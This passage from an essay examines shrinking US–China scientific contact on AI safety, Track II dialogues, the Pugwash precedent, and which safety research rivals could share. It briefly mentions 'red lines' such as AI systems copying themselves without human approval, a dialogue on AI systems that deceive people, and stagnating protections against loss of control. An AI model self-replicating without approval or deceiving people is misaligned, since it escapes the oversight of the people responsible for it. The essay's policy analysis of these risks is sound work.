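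The Chinese government has limited contact too. In early 2025, news organisations reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. A year later, China stopped the founders of Manus, an AI start-up that Meta wanted to buy, from leaving the country, according to ThreatCluster's *China's AI Talent Exodus Sparks Boycott of US Conference Amid Sanctions Dispute* (2026), which compiles other outlets' reports. The Manus case was about a business deal, and these reports do not show how many ordinary researchers have been unable to travel. But companies build the most advanced models, so limits on their staff matter a good deal for discussion of risk. Washington could not remove those limits by changing its own policy.

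### Dialogues that brought scientists together

While ordinary contact shrank, scientists and policy experts set up meetings specifically about AI. Many of these were *Track II dialogues*, policy talks between experts who do not officially represent their governments. Yaqi Li argues in a prize-winning student essay, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), that this kind of cooperation grew stronger as official cooperation broke down.

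Li's main example is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University. It began in October 2019, while the China Initiative was under way, and has held 12 rounds with delegations of nearly 40 experts in all. Private foundations fund it, so conditions on federal grants do not apply to it. In 2024 the two sides published a glossary giving American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security, and they updated it in January 2026.

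The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more technical. Leading researchers from China and the West have met through them since October 2023, first at Ditchley Park in England, then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing, participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without human approval and helping to develop weapons. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people.

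Other joint work from 2025 and 2026 includes:

- **The Singapore Consensus**, a 2025 statement of priorities for AI safety research with 88 signatories from 11 countries.
- **The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)**, which Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal chaired. China nominated a member of its advisory panel, although the panel gave only technical feedback.
- **A workshop at Fudan University** in March 2026, where researchers from the Safe AI Forum, the American organisation behind the International Dialogues, compared the two countries' rules for advanced AI with Chinese scholars.
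- **A safety forum in Shanghai** in July 2026, where the speakers included Bengio, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson and the Chinese researchers Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

The dialogues replaced some of the lost contact, and they are a lot of activity for a subject that hardly anyone discussed across borders in 2018. In one respect they are better than what they replaced, because the organisers choose people who care about AI risk, whereas two chemists writing papers together would not have been discussing it.

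But the dialogues reach few people, and participants might spend only a few days together, whereas a professor and a visiting student talk every week for years. The early dialogues also covered a wide range of topics. By May 2024 Concordia AI had counted eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, and only two of them focused on the safety of advanced systems. Several of the most prominent Western participants, such as Bengio, work outside the United States.

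### Did the participants already know each other?

If the dialogues depend on friendships from graduate school or joint research, they will become harder to organise as those friendships die out. Participants' careers suggest this is a real concern. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who helped convene the International Dialogues, taught at American universities for almost three decades before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. Zhang Ya-Qin, another convener, earned his doctorate at George Washington University and later ran Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. Xue Lan has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, and Zhou Bowen worked for IBM in New York. Singer and colleagues also find that leading figures in Chinese AI safety had earlier international connections.

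All four men built their American ties before the China Initiative. Yao is nearly 80, and a 35-year-old Chinese scientist is less likely to have an American career like his. Many of his potential successors may never have lived abroad.

These careers show a shared background, but not that any two participants knew each other beforehand. Senior Chinese scientists of that generation very often trained in the United States, so a meeting about almost any scientific subject would have included some who had. Organisers also tend to invite people who speak English well and have foreign contacts. A better test would be to look for direct links in the participants' past papers and supervisors, and then do the same for equally senior scientists who did not attend.

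The younger organisers met by a different route. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, and Fynn Heide, a co-founder of the Safe AI Forum, both had ties to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford. Li regards this network as resilient because its former members now work in many institutions. The network also suggests that such ties can form outside American graduate schools. However, a network of a handful of people from one centre is fragile, and an institute in Oxford cannot replace the thousands of student places that American universities offered.

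### Would the discussions have mattered?

The hardest claim to establish is that scientists' conversations lead to safer AI. Li, who values the dialogues, concedes that they rarely reach policymakers. Most Americans who attend them have little contact with those who brief Congress on AI, and there is no procedure for adding the glossary's definitions to American technical standards. Chinese participants are closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but leaves foreign colleagues unsure whether they are hearing a scientist's own view.

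Scientists can also affect safety directly by changing how laboratories test their models. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 article in AI Frontiers, describes Chinese risk evaluations as converging with American and British work. Personal contact may have helped, but Chinese and American researchers can also read each other's test methods online. Better discussion has not guaranteed better results, either. Concordia AI's risk monitoring in early 2026 found that protections against misuse were improving, while those against losing control of AI systems had stagnated.

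The best-known precedent is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. In 1957, during the Cold War, 22 scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. One was Zhou Peiyuan, a Chinese physicist with a doctorate from the California Institute of Technology. The meetings continued, and in 1995 Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders.

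Pugwash scientists worked on problems that diplomats could not easily solve. In 1962 some of them proposed sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", to detect underground nuclear tests with fewer foreign inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. But the two governments could not agree on inspections, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not cover underground tests. Historians still disagree about how much Pugwash influenced the treaties that followed.

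*Finding Safe Zones for Science*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, makes the broader claim that scientists who had worked together across the Iron Curtain helped their governments through difficult negotiations, and that American and Iranian scientists did the same before the nuclear deal with Iran. It doesn't measure how much they helped, and people remember successful negotiations more easily than scientific friendships that led nowhere.

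American and Soviet scientists wrote very few papers together in 1957, far fewer than Americans and Chinese do now, but they still held useful talks at Pugwash. A 20% fall in joint papers therefore need not prevent Americans and Chinese from talking about AI.

Nuclear weapons were an easier subject in other ways too. Everyone had seen what they did to Hiroshima, while researchers still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI will be. Many of the physicists at Pugwash had worked on the bombs or advised the governments that owned them, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI models, and a professor at Berkeley or Tsinghua may not know how they work. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, but no instrument can yet detect a dangerous training run from abroad.

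### Can scientists share safety research without sharing capabilities?

Joint safety research can also make AI systems more powerful, so some people would see the loss of some of it as a benefit. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes the model better behaved and also much more useful. Chinese researchers who learned the method from American safety researchers would also have learned how to build a better product.

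Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks in working with a rival. The research could advance AI capabilities everywhere, or it could help the rival catch up. It could expose other secrets, such as power grid weaknesses that researchers must study to assess the danger of AI cyberattacks. A partner could also do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. The paper then considers how serious these risks are in four areas of safety research.

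| Area | Example | Main dangers | Suitability for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a partner builds in a way to cheat | Better |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country pushes standards that favour its own companies | Better |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety experiments | A partner uses it to build more capable systems or tampers with it | Worse |
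| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks | Researchers reveal sensitive knowledge or ways to get more out of a model | Worse |

Verification is a relatively safe subject for cooperation because it checks a claim that someone has already made and usually adds nothing to what a model can do. American and Soviet scientists did similar work during the Cold War. In 1988 they measured each other's nuclear explosions to compare ways of checking compliance with a limit on tests. Evaluations are riskier because testers try to draw out a model's best performance, which can reveal ways to improve it. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to think step by step greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built that technique into their products.

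These rankings are the paper's judgements, not measurements. The team assessed risks and left the benefits of each area for later work, so a harmless topic could rank well even if it is not very useful. All 22 authors gave affiliations outside China. Chinese scientists might worry about other things, such as inspectors in their data centres learning how they get around American limits on chip exports.

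The line between areas is also blurry. A test for biased answers is an evaluation, but sharing it reveals little. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in July 2026 that each technique should be judged by the balance of its effects on safety and capability. By that standard, Americans should want even their adversaries to use a method that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety and capability precisely enough to give such figures for a real technique. The Endowment also noted that future safety breakthroughs could come from China, in which case American researchers would lose by staying away.

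The papers that went unwritten would probably have posed little risk to American security, since researchers publish most work on fairness or data poisoning openly anyway. But discussions of what the newest models can do and how their safeguards fail, which are the most useful for preventing a disaster, are also the most likely to reveal valuable information.

### Proposals for safe areas of cooperation

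Several researchers have suggested sorting subjects in advance so that scientists do not have to guess what their governments will tolerate. *Finding Safe Zones for Science* places subjects on a grid according to how much both countries would gain from working together and how likely the work is to cause a political dispute. Subjects such as radio astronomy offer large gains at low risk. AI offers gains too, but its military uses make it politically risky, and the article recommends such projects only if they have strong supporters in both countries who will defend them if relations worsen.

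*Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026) favors a traffic-light system for research fields. Green fields would be fully open, yellow fields would need advice or registration, and red fields would be closed to foreign partners. Scientific societies and universities would help classify each field, which should produce better decisions than leaving it to officials who do not know the science.

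AI safety fits badly into this scheme. It meets one of the tests for green, since no country can solve the problem alone, but the red category draws on government lists of critical technologies, which include AI. The rules for yellow are inconsistent, because one part of the proposal limits collaboration in yellow fields to American allies while another encourages work with China where China leads. A researcher who wanted to study AI verification with a colleague in Shanghai wouldn't know whether the scheme allowed it. To help, the scheme would have to classify topics within AI separately, as Bucknall and colleagues do.

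Some Chinese scholars also favour narrower cooperation. Zhao Minghao and Chen Yutong of Fudan University argue that scientific ties can steady relations if both governments stay in contact and set clear boundaries, according to the South China Morning Post. An article from Tsinghua CISS, the centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, proposes more expert talks on the risks of advanced AI, joint discussion of testing, and better communication about major AI incidents.

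Incident reporting looks like the easiest of these to start with. Scientists could agree on what counts as an incident and what a report should contain without showing each other a model or its code. They could do much of this at open conferences, even under NSF's planned ban on joint research with listed Chinese institutions.
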